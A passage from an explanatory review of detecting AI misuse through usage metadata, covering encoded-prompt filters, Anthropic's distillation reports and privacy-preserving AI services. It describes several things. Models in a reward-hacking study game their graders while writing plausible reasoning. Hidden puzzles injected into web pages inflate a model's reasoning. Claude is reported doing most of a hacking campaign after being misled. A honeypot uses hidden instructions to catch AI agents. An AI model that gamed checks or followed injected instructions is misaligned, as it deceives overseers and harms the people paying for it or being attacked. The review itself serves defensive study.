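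But 23 of the 27 missed attacks were written by people, and the classifier caught no human-written attacks. These prompts were in ordinary language, with perplexity and length similar to those of harmless prompts. The results are therefore good evidence that length can reduce false alarms when looking for one kind of attack, but they are poor evidence that it can reveal harmful requests in general. Alon and Kamfonas did not report how well length would have worked alone.

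The low number of false alarms may also depend on the normal prompts, about two-thirds of which came from one collection of instructions. The researchers say that data closer to real use would be better.

### Later tests of filters for strange text

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Google researchers, tests a perplexity filter on attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish and badly against one that produces readable text. The paper also warns that prompts with code, web addresses or mathematics could cause many false alarms. These results agree with those from 2023, although the models and attacks were newer.

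They also describe calculating perplexity separately for short stretches of the prompt. This addresses a weakness of using a single average, which can hide a short strange passage in a long prompt. If a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 30 and 20 strange ones with a perplexity of 30,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 950. With 980 ordinary tokens instead, it is only about 34, close to the 30 of the ordinary tokens alone.

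*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) presents a more recent filter that uses much less information. It divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens to detect prompts that users have disguised with a cipher or another encoding. Some models can decode such prompts even when the safety filter in front of them cannot.

This works because the software that splits text into tokens gives each common word or word part its own token. Encoded text contains few of these, so the software breaks it into smaller pieces. In one of the researchers' examples, a 613-character English passage took 128 tokens with GPT-4o, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-shifting cipher, the passage still had 613 characters but took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for GPT-4o was 2.92 characters per token.

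Zychlinski and Kainan collected almost 20,000 ordinary English prompts and made five encoded versions of each. With each of four token sets, from models by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba, the filter classified at least 99.7% of all the prompts correctly. It worked even on prompts of about three tokens.

Accuracy slightly overstates how well the filter would work in use, because five out of every six prompts in the test were encoded. When the researchers compared ordinary prompts with one encoding at a time, the accuracy for GPT-4o's tokens was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. Since the figure was the same for all four, nearly all the errors were probably false alarms on the same ordinary prompts, which would mean the filter flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. That is a low rate for a filter this simple, but a service with a million ordinary prompts a day would get about 8,000 false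 alarms daily.

The filter needs only two counts, so a provider could apply it without storing the text or having anyone read it. Of the detectors in these experiments, it comes closest to showing that metadata about a prompt can reveal a specific kind of misuse.

The test shows that the filter can find encoded text, but not that it can find harmful requests, because the researchers encoded ordinary prompts. Developers often send encoded files or program data for good reasons. The filter also misclassified ordinary Chinese and Arabic prompts as encoded English, because they too have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest running the text through a second set of tokens, made mainly for English, to recognise these languages first. Other languages that models split into many tokens could also cause false alarms, which would mostly affect the people who speak them.

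### Success after too little reasoning

The amount of reasoning before an answer could also be a sign that a model is cheating. A model rewarded for correct answers during training may learn to exploit a flaw in the task, such as a visible answer key, instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is misbehaviour by the model rather than by a customer, but detecting it is the most direct test so far of reasoning effort as a warning sign.

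In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) started from the idea that cheating usually takes less effort than solving the problem. They trained small open models on deliberately flawed mathematics and programming tasks. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the program that marked the answers accepted any negative number.

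The models learned to exploit the flaws but still wrote out plausible reasoning. One model worked through a problem about arranging books, reached a wrong number, and earned the reward by putting a minus sign in front of it. The length of the reasoning changed in much the same way during training for models that cheated and models that did not, so it did not reveal the cheating.

So the researchers measured effort indirectly, with a method called TRACE. They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether the answer would have earned the reward. For mathematics, they averaged the reward over five answers at each point. They then plotted the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and measured the area under the curve.

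Suppose that two models each write 2,000 tokens of reasoning, so counting tokens would not distinguish them. The first needs at least 90% of its reasoning to earn the reward, which gives it a score of about 0.1. The second has copied the answer from the prompt and earns the reward at any point after the first 10%, so its score is about 0.9.

TRACE treats a response as cheating if its score is higher than the model's average before training. In one test, a model trained on flawed tasks answered problems with and without the flaw. For mathematics, TRACE's F1 score was close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. For programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1. When only some of the mathematics training problems had a flaw, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

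The method also helped find an unknown flaw. The researchers divided the responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the ID numbers as the difference.

These results support the idea that effort can reveal cheating, but not that a provider can measure effort by counting tokens. Wang and colleagues needed the reasoning text, the ability to restart the model partway through it, and a program to grade the answers. A provider has all three when it trains its own model, but it rarely has a way to grade answers to customers' questions. A cloud host or network operator normally has none of the three.

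The smallest model in the programming tests, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to earn the reward without writing any reasoning. The researchers left it out of that comparison because neither TRACE nor the language model that read the reasoning had anything to examine. But a simple count of reasoning tokens might have been enough in this case, since a sudden fall to zero with rewards still high would have been easy to notice.

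The researchers tested TRACE on flaws they designed themselves, and they note that real ones may be subtler. The threshold is also valid only if the model was not cheating before training. An honest model would still get a high score if it habitually kept reasoning after finding the answer, and it could get one if it guessed well on multiple-choice questions.

### Attacks that make a model reason too long

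An unusually high token count can be a sign of an attack on whoever pays for the model. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid irrelevant puzzles in material, such as a web page or a software project, that a model would read while answering someone else's question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then gave the user a normal answer, and the app's developer paid for the extra tokens.

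| Request | Normal reasoning tokens | Reasoning tokens under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did people first land on Mars? (general puzzle) | 384 | 10,624 | 27.7 times |
| The same question (puzzle adapted to the page) | 384 | 5,888 | 15.3 times |
| Write a blackjack game (coding agent) | 215 | 9,693 | 45.1 times |

These are single examples. Across three collections of questions, the researchers report increases of 13, 46 and 12 times, but their detailed description gives lower figures for the last collection, of up to 11, 8 and 7 times for its three kinds of task.

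Long reasoning can be expensive. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that price, 384 reasoning tokens cost about 10 cents and 10,624 cost $2.87. Many apps charge their users a fixed fee or nothing, so the developer pays for the extra tokens. Long reasoning can also delay other customers' requests.

Such an attack should be easy to see in the usage records of an app that answers simple questions, because the visible answer has its usual length but the reasoning token count is many times higher than normal. An alarm at 5,000 reasoning tokens would have caught all three examples in the table without the developer having to read anything. A limit on reasoning tokens would also cap the cost, whereas an alarm based on the final count goes off only after the model has used them.

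On a general service, the same alarm would be much less useful. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens for an innocent but difficult question, and 10,624 is well within that range. The count is also a poor measure of how difficult or sophisticated a task would seem to a person. In tests on three models, Kumar and colleagues found that Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923, so a provider using the count to find advanced work would have ranked the Sudoku puzzles higher.

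In the experiments, existing defences were largely ineffective or made the model worse at its task. Detecting that a request used too many tokens is easier than finding the text responsible, because each hidden puzzle looks harmless by itself.

Neither this work nor the study of cheating tested whether customers' harmful requests take more or less reasoning than lawful ones. There is no obvious reason to expect a consistent difference. Planning a cyberattack may take a lot of reasoning, but so may repairing the software it targets, and writing a threatening letter may take almost none.

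### Whether the count can be trusted

All of this assumes that the number of reasoning tokens is accurate and means roughly the same thing across requests. A developer cannot check the reported total against the hidden text. If the total were too high, by mistake or on purpose, the developer would pay too much and any alarm based on the count would be wrong. An outside auditor could check the total if the provider recorded a tamper-proof fingerprint of the hidden tokens and let the auditor inspect a random sample. The auditor would also have to check that the tokens were real reasoning, since a provider could add meaningless ones to increase the bill. Without an audit, a developer can compare the count with the response time, but only roughly, because server load also affects response time.

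Even an exact count of reasoning tokens varies for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as the effort level the developer chose. The same model can write different amounts of reasoning for the same question, so Kumar and colleagues had to average several attempts to compare their puzzles. They also found that newer models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as older ones, so a threshold set for one model could produce many false alarms after an upgrade.

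The count may also be a poor measure of the work behind an answer. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, cheating models wrote long reasoning they did not need. But in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI found that this ability grows as the initial training of models improves. For such models, a low count could mean that the question was easy, that the model took a shortcut, or that it did difficult work without writing it down.

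## Reports from AI companies and governments on misuse found through usage patterns

Anthropic has published several reports on misuse of its Claude models, including hacking, fraud and distillation by rival companies. Its reports on distillation give many figures for the number of accounts and requests involved, but very few error rates.

### Three campaigns reported in February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million pairs of requests and answers exchanged through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers.

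| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic linked them to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
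| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with about 1% of the exchanges compared with almost four-fifths for MiniMax, but it showed the clearest signs of coordination. Its accounts had identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest developers also switch on the first day, so a quick switch by one account is weak evidence of misuse. Hundreds of accounts switching together while posing as unrelated customers is more suspicious.

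### Which clues were metadata

Anthropic's clues fall into two groups. An honest customer could produce almost any single clue, and the last column gives a possible innocent explanation for each.

| Clue | Kind | Who else might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Very many requests | Metadata | A company processing its archive |
| Accounts active in the same pattern at the same times | Metadata | Branches of one company running the same scheduled program |
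| Shared payment methods or network addresses | Metadata | Colleagues |
| Quick move to a new model | Metadata | Developers who always want the latest model |
| Details that match a rival's staff | Metadata | An employee's private project |
| Many variations of one prompt | Content | Any app that puts its users' text into a template |
| Focus on a few abilities useful for training a model | Content | Researchers who compare models |
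| Requests to write out the reasoning behind an answer | Content | A teacher, or a developer checking for mistakes |

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but it is much harder to explain tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts as honest use.

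These clues do not include answer length, response time or the computing used per request. "Timing" here means the hours when accounts were active or the weeks when a campaign ran. Metadata can match someone's public profile only if they include information about that person's identity, which token counts lack.

Anthropic also seems to have used metadata more to identify the culprits than to find the campaigns. It says it named each developer based on network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, along with reports from other companies in some cases. When it explains how the traffic differed from normal use, it cites the volume, structure and focus of the prompts, and only volume is metadata. The account is therefore good evidence that volume and coordination help an investigator who can also read prompts and check payments, but weak evidence that they would be enough on their own.

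### Larger campaigns and missed traffic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further distillation by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
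| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Some of this traffic would have been hard to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and kept copies for training. Real people had written the requests for their own purposes, so the lengths, subjects and timing would have looked like those of any busy app. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's accounts averaged up to about 860 requests each per day at the campaign's peak, so a limit on daily requests per account that caught Alibaba could easily have missed Moonshot.

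SenseTime, one of the other two companies, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Because a buyer of transcripts sends no requests, the provider sees only the original users, who may not know that an intermediary is selling their conversations.

The counts for Alibaba show how uncertain such totals are. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported on a June letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September figure of 151 million covers an overlapping period. If the June count was complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That rate is possible, since the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have discovered later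 that some of the earlier traffic it had attributed to other customers came from Alibaba, in which case its June count missed a large part of a campaign it was already investigating.

Anthropic does not publish every campaign it finds, and the number it misses is unknown. It describes the cases in the September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. It also has a political interest in the subject. Anthropic has long supported US limits on chip exports to China, and it argued in its February announcement that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. This is no reason to think its counts are false, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic has not released the underlying account records.

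Anthropic's accounts of the campaigns include no replies from the companies it accuses. China has dismissed the wider American claims about distillation, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation ahead* (2026) reported in September.

### What US agencies advise companies to watch

That month, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Federal Bureau of Investigation made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They believe that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

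The agencies advise AI companies to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and to monitor three usage signals that require no content:

- The ratio of subscriptions to usage. The agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If ten people share a subscription meant for one, its usage may be far higher than one person would normally need. So may that of a single programmer whose agents work through the night.
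- New accounts that go straight to maximum use. Most new customers try a model out before they rely on it, whereas someone who opens an account to collect training data has no reason to wait. A company that moves a finished product from another provider may also need full capacity on the first day.
- Enterprise-scale throughput, meaning as many requests as a large company would send. This is most suspicious when the account claims to belong to an individual or a small firm.

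These signals are plausible, and a provider already has the data for all three. But the agencies' summary gives no thresholds, detection rates or false-positive rates.

Another recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. Mistaken suspicions would then be harder to correct, because a customer who gets slightly worse answers may never find out, while a blocked customer knows something is wrong and can complain.

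The advisory adds some weight to Anthropic's claims because it covers models from several American companies. However, it does not clearly separate what the agencies found from what companies told them, and at least one passage gets dates wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September.

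### The fall in extracted reasoning

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early results that distillers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data under its new defences. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a more exact version, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

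The figure leaves out final answers, which distillers can also use for training. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes Anthropic's test of how much the reasoning matters. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while a model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Summaries are clearly less useful, but measuring how much the second model still gained from Claude requires its score before the training.

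Anthropic used three layers of defence:

1. It restricted access to the reasoning. For some models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can no longer edit the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, which had been a common way to extract it. Older models also cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
2. A classifier with two stages checks for requests that try to obtain protected reasoning, and blocks them.
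3. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and Anthropic charges for some blocked requests.

It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

The first layer is a product change that applies equally to every account it covers, suspected or not. The second, a classifier, examines the purpose of a request. Only the stricter limits and the bans respond to an account's behaviour over time, and even these may rely partly on the classifier. The reported fall covers all the measures together, and Anthropic introduced them at different times, so it does not show how much monitoring contributed. The product changes and the classifier probably caused most of the fall, because they act directly on the reasoning tokens counted in the figure. Bans alone had not stopped Alibaba, which moved its traffic to a second group of accounts when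 Anthropic closed the first.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that the reported reduction is based on Anthropic's own estimate of what distillers took. That estimate would leave out any extraction that Anthropic fails to recognise. For example, if distillers used to take 100 million reasoning tokens a week and Anthropic now detects them taking 5 million, it would report a fall of 95%. If they also took 20 million undetected, the real fall would be 75%. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new defences, and that it does not know how long the improvement will last.

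### Who pays for a false alarm

The classifiers' reported false-positive rate, below 0.1% of innocent requests, is one of the few error rates that any company has published for such a system. At just under 0.1%, almost 1,000 of every million innocent requests would be wrongly blocked, and an app that sent 5,000 a day would have about five blocked on average. Some apps are probably affected more than others, since one that asks Claude to explain its reasoning is more likely to resemble an extraction attempt than one that translates menus.

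The classifiers' false-positive rate does not measure how many accounts Anthropic bans or limits by mistake, or how many extraction attempts the classifiers miss. The rate could be below 0.1% even if one in 20 banned accounts belonged to an honest customer.

Customers may have to pay for requests that the classifiers block by mistake. Radar Digital reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain requests it blocks before Claude responds, in categories where it measures a false positive rate below 0.1%. The charge is meant to discourage repeated attempts. But the developer of a legitimate app that often triggers the classifiers could pay for many unanswered requests, and might also face the stricter limits meant for distillers.

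Anthropic treats some other signals more cautiously. When its systems detect possible resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can ask the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This is sensible for an uncertain signal because most honest customers who trigger it can pass the check.

According to 许, Anthropic's defences also cost it meaningful revenue, because it refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A provider that looks less carefully for distillers earns more in the short term, so a lack of reports from other companies may mean only that they have not looked as hard.

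### Stolen accounts

When a thief uses someone else's AI account, the owner can compare the usage record with what the account normally does and ask colleagues whether anyone has started a new project. This makes a sudden rise in cost much easier to investigate than it would be in a search for distillers among millions of strangers.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, named the practice "LLMjacking" in 2024. It calculated that a victim could be billed more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, where the thief uses all the capacity available to the account.

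Thieves who use less computing may be harder to notice. Anthropic describes a group of criminals who stole AI keys while breaking into several companies. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. If a thief used $50 of computing a day on an account that normally costs $20 a month, the first day's use would exceed two months' normal spending. At a company that spends about $5,000 a day, with daily changes of 10%, an extra $50 would fall within the normal variation.

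Cost reveals that a key was stolen, but not what the thief is using it for. Someone writing malicious software with a stolen key may run up the same bill as someone doing homework with it. This hardly matters to the owner, who has reason to cancel the key either way.

Stolen accounts also make distillers harder to find. The resellers that serve Chinese developers often use keys stolen from legitimate companies, so suspicious traffic may come from a real business's account with a valid payment card and years of normal use.

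### An AI-run hacking campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few important decisions. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing.

At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace that no human hacker could match. Anthropic first reported the rate as thousands of requests per second but soon corrected it. The original figure would have been extraordinary for a single customer, whereas a few programs running at once can easily make several requests a second.

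Anthropic also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote. This fitted a program searching stolen files, since a person who wanted help would have needed more explanation. The amount of text suggested automation but not harm, because an agent that looks for bugs in its owner's software also reads a great deal, writes little and works faster than any person. As lawful agents have become common, inhuman speed has become a weaker sign of misuse.

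According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but the attacks were already under way by then. Its account does not give the detection threshold or the number of lawful customers who had shown similar activity. After detection, investigators needed the content to establish what Claude had been doing.

The same way of working has since spread, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported finding it among every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals. In one case, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. An ordinary program could also take about one set a minute, so the speed alone would not have shown that AI was involved.

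### A trap that timed its attackers

Response time can also help the target of an attack. In 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, set up deliberately insecure servers, known as a honeypot, to attract hackers and find out how many were AI agents. Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov, who designed the honeypot, described it in *LLM Agent Honeypot*.

The honeypot used two tests. First, it showed attackers hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. Second, it measured how quickly the attacker responded, because a person can also follow the instructions, but a language model is usually faster, responding in under 1.5 seconds.

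In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and found eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million attempts. By the spring of 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported more than 11 million attempts and still eight possible agents. Two had passed both tests. The other six had followed the instructions but had answered too slowly for the researchers to rule out a person.

Response time was therefore useful as a second test, after the first had removed almost all ordinary programs. It would have been a poor test by itself, because simple attack programs also respond faster than people. The same time limit may not suit later models, which may reason for many seconds before acting and so respond as slowly as a person. The count of agents is a minimum, because the honeypot could not identify agents that ignored the hidden instructions.

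## Evidence from services, networks and cloud hosts that cannot read the content

Anthropic's investigators could use account records to find suspicious customers and then read their conversations to learn what they were doing. Some AI services have given up the ability to read conversations, and many company networks and cloud hosts never had it. They have to rely on metadata, user reports, or safeguards built into the model.

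### AI services that shut themselves out

Some services promise to keep no content. Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, says it erases each question to its AI assistant, Lumo, once the server has answered it. A program could in principle check a question before the server erases it, but investigators who became suspicious of an account a week later would have no readable conversations to examine.

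Other services process prompts inside a trusted execution environment, where the processor encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Apple, Google and Meta all run such services. The founder of the messaging app Signal has also launched one, a chatbot described in heise online's *Confer*.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains how a request reaches the sealed machine:

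1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp app but not whose phone it is.
2. A relay run by another company passes on the connection without the phone's network address.
3. The sealed machine sends a signed fingerprint of its software, and the phone checks this against a log kept by a third party.
4. The phone sends the request, encrypted with a key that Meta cannot obtain.
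5. The machine returns an encrypted answer and keeps no messages after the session.

Meta first used this system to summarise messages and suggest wording. In May 2026 it added Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to its chatbot.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post comparing these services, reports that researchers with physical access to the machines broke three widely used kinds of sealed hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. But an operator that follows its own design cannot read the prompts.

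### How these services deal with abuse

Meta relies largely on the chatbot itself to handle misuse. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, says the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely" (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*).

Some of the models inside the sealed machine may classify the text they receive. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) says the system hides even the size of the traffic to and from these models. If a classifier sent a longer message for a harmful request than for a harmless one, an employee who could see only the sizes could work out the result. Meta has therefore deliberately removed a signal that could have helped it find misuse.

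The design also makes it hard to notice repeated attempts. If one person received 50 refusals in a month, Meta would have no record linking those refusals. Meta can still limit heavy use, because each anonymous credential works only a fixed number of times. In the paper, "abuse detection" means monitoring the machines for tampering, not finding users who ask for forbidden help.

Meta's engineers receive some measurements from the sealed machines, including total processor and memory use and the graphics chips' power draw, but only at a time resolution that Meta considers safe. Since each machine serves many users, a rise in its power draw shows that it is busy, but not who is using it or why. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* similarly requires that server metrics and error logs be collected without undermining privacy.

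Some text leaves Meta's sealed machines. When the chatbot needs current information, it can send up to five web searches per prompt, each at most 100 characters long, and Meta's ordinary systems can read them. The searches carry no user identity, so Meta could not tell from a worrying search whose account to investigate. Users can also turn searches off.

Timing can help link a request to the person who sent it. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that Google hired to examine its Private AI Compute service, found a timing side channel that could unmask users under certain conditions, though the finding does not concern the content of their requests. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the weakness was in the relay that hides users' network addresses. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users creates a lot of noise.

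Proton has more data to check for misuse because its users have accounts. Its chief operating officer, Raphael Auphan, told Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that a dedicated team trains models to recognise suspicious sign-ups, such as clusters of accounts created by bots. He was talking about Proton's services in general, where email is a common target for criminals, and acknowledged that such methods can produce false positives. They would not detect a single person with an ordinary account who asks Lumo for help with a crime.

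OpenAI has proposed a compromise for its own future private service. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. The forum post questions what would stop a provider from widening the criteria once any conversations can leave the sealed system. It suggests that the system itself should publish verifiable counts of how often reviewers see a conversation. OpenAI's plan would check the content automatically, so it does not support the idea that metadata would be enough.

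These companies describe their designs in detail but give no figures for how much misuse they catch or miss. Older online services offer more evidence.

### A survey of methods that need no content

Riana Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed online services about how they detect abuse. She sent the survey to 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations and analysed answers from 13 people at 11 of them. The services, which together served billions of people, included WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Instagram's messaging, an email service and a discussion site with about 2,000 monthly users.

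Pfefferkorn calls a method "content-oblivious" if it does not require the provider to be able to open users' messages at will. This includes using metadata and relying on user reports, in which the recipient of an abusive message chooses to show it to the provider.

Nine of the 13 respondents said their service used metadata against abuse. All nine services used network addresses, account names and the frequency or volume of actions, such as messages sent per minute. Pfefferkorn also asked all 13 respondents whether automatic content scanning, metadata or user reports were most useful for each kind of abuse.

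| Kind of abuse | Services using metadata for it (of 9) | Scanning most useful | Metadata most useful | User reports most useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and fake accounts | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Phishing and malware | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse images | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Other child sexual exploitation, such as grooming | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Harassment and threats | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
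| False information | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pornography | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Metadata never ranked first on its own. It did best against spam, where it tied with the other two methods, and against bots. Both usually involve many similar actions. It did worst where the harm lies in the content of a message. Nobody chose it for self-harm, and only one person chose it for hate speech.

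Metadata can help find child sexual abuse images without being enough on its own. Eight of the nine services used it for this purpose, but none of the respondents considered it the most useful method. Several also said they used metadata to decide what a human moderator should review, but a service that cannot read its content could do this only if a user submitted the message.

The survey measured opinions, not detection rates. It did not define "most useful", so some respondents may have considered the number of cases found and others the number of false alarms. Many respondents came from Pfefferkorn's professional network. With only 13 respondents, a difference of one or two answers means little. The large gaps are more informative, such as the one for harassment, where user reports received seven votes and metadata received one.

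### WhatsApp's bans for bulk messaging

WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, but its *Stopping Abuse* (2019) reports more than two million account bans a month for bulk or automated messaging. About 1.5 billion people used the service each month at the time, so this was roughly one ban for every 750 users. Meta's more recent *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* puts the number at tens of millions a month.

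WhatsApp looks for abuse at three stages. At registration, it checks whether similar phone numbers or the same computer network have recently been involved in abuse. About 20% of the bans in 2019 came at this stage, before the account had sent any messages. Once an account is active, WhatsApp examines how fast the account sends messages and creates groups. Finally, it looks at reports and blocks by other users.

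Some cases are easy to judge, such as WhatsApp's example of an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering. Others depend on context. A new account that writes to dozens of people who do not have its number may belong to a spammer or to someone telling friends about a new phone, so WhatsApp considers earlier signs, including how suspicious the registration looked.

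More than 75% of the accounts WhatsApp banned had no recent user report. This is the best evidence from a deployed service that a provider can act against one kind of abuse on a huge scale without reading messages. But WhatsApp used user reports as well as behaviour to improve its models, and an account with no recent reports could still resemble others that users had reported.

The 75% is also a share of the bans, so it does not measure how many spammers WhatsApp missed or how many innocent people it banned. The company calls mistaken bans rare and lets users appeal, but gives no error rate. Even if only 1% of two million monthly bans were mistakes, 20,000 people a month would wrongly lose their accounts.

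### How AI use differs from messaging

The most important difference is that a conversation with an AI has no other person in it who could report misuse. Someone who receives a threat on WhatsApp can report it, but when a misuser asks a chatbot how to write one, only the misuser sees the answer, and the victim may never learn that an AI was involved. A private AI service therefore lacks user reporting, the method that Pfefferkorn's respondents most often considered the most useful.

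Spam is also harmful because of its volume, which a service can measure directly from metadata, whereas a single AI answer could do serious harm and the request for it might look like any other. Automation breaks WhatsApp's rules and looks suspicious because ordinary users type one message at a time. Many AI customers, however, pay for access so that their programs can send thousands of requests.

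The comparison is closer for misuse that needs many accounts or requests, because distillers who open accounts in bulk, resellers and thieves with stolen keys face some of the same obstacles as spammers. A private AI service that requires accounts could adapt WhatsApp's registration checks to look for them. Anonymous credentials would make this harder, because the service could check an account when issuing a credential but could not link later requests to that account.

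### Unapproved agents on company computers

A company may want to know which AI agents its employees run, even if it never reads what they write. Canale and Soulis built an open-source detector that finds these agents. It runs every hour on Windows computers, takes about 0.15 seconds per scan, and shows the user a notice instead of blocking the agent.

They argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent. A typical coding agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that downloads and installs software. Any agent can have what they call a behavioural twin, the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. The detector therefore also checks what the program is connected to, using a list of 184 entries for AI services, and looks at installed software, settings and the computer's record of programs it has run.

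The researchers repeated the test five times, using 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two simple rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. The new detector flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

Whether the detector finds an agent depends mostly on timing. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector relies on the computer's temporary record of the domain names it has looked up, which lasts one to five minutes. An agent that worked intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. If the scans were independent, eight of them over a working day would have about a 96% chance of finding such an agent (1 − (2/3)⁸). But the detector missed agents that ran only briefly, and later scans could not detect them. It also missed agents that used an unlisted relay or ran inside a Linux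 system on the same machine.

Canale and Soulis say their test, on a single workstation, is too small to rank detectors. It does show why identity matters more than behaviour for this task. Finding an unapproved agent is also different from finding misuse, since an employee may use one for ordinary work and an approved agent may leak data.

### Leaks that the agent's answer did not show

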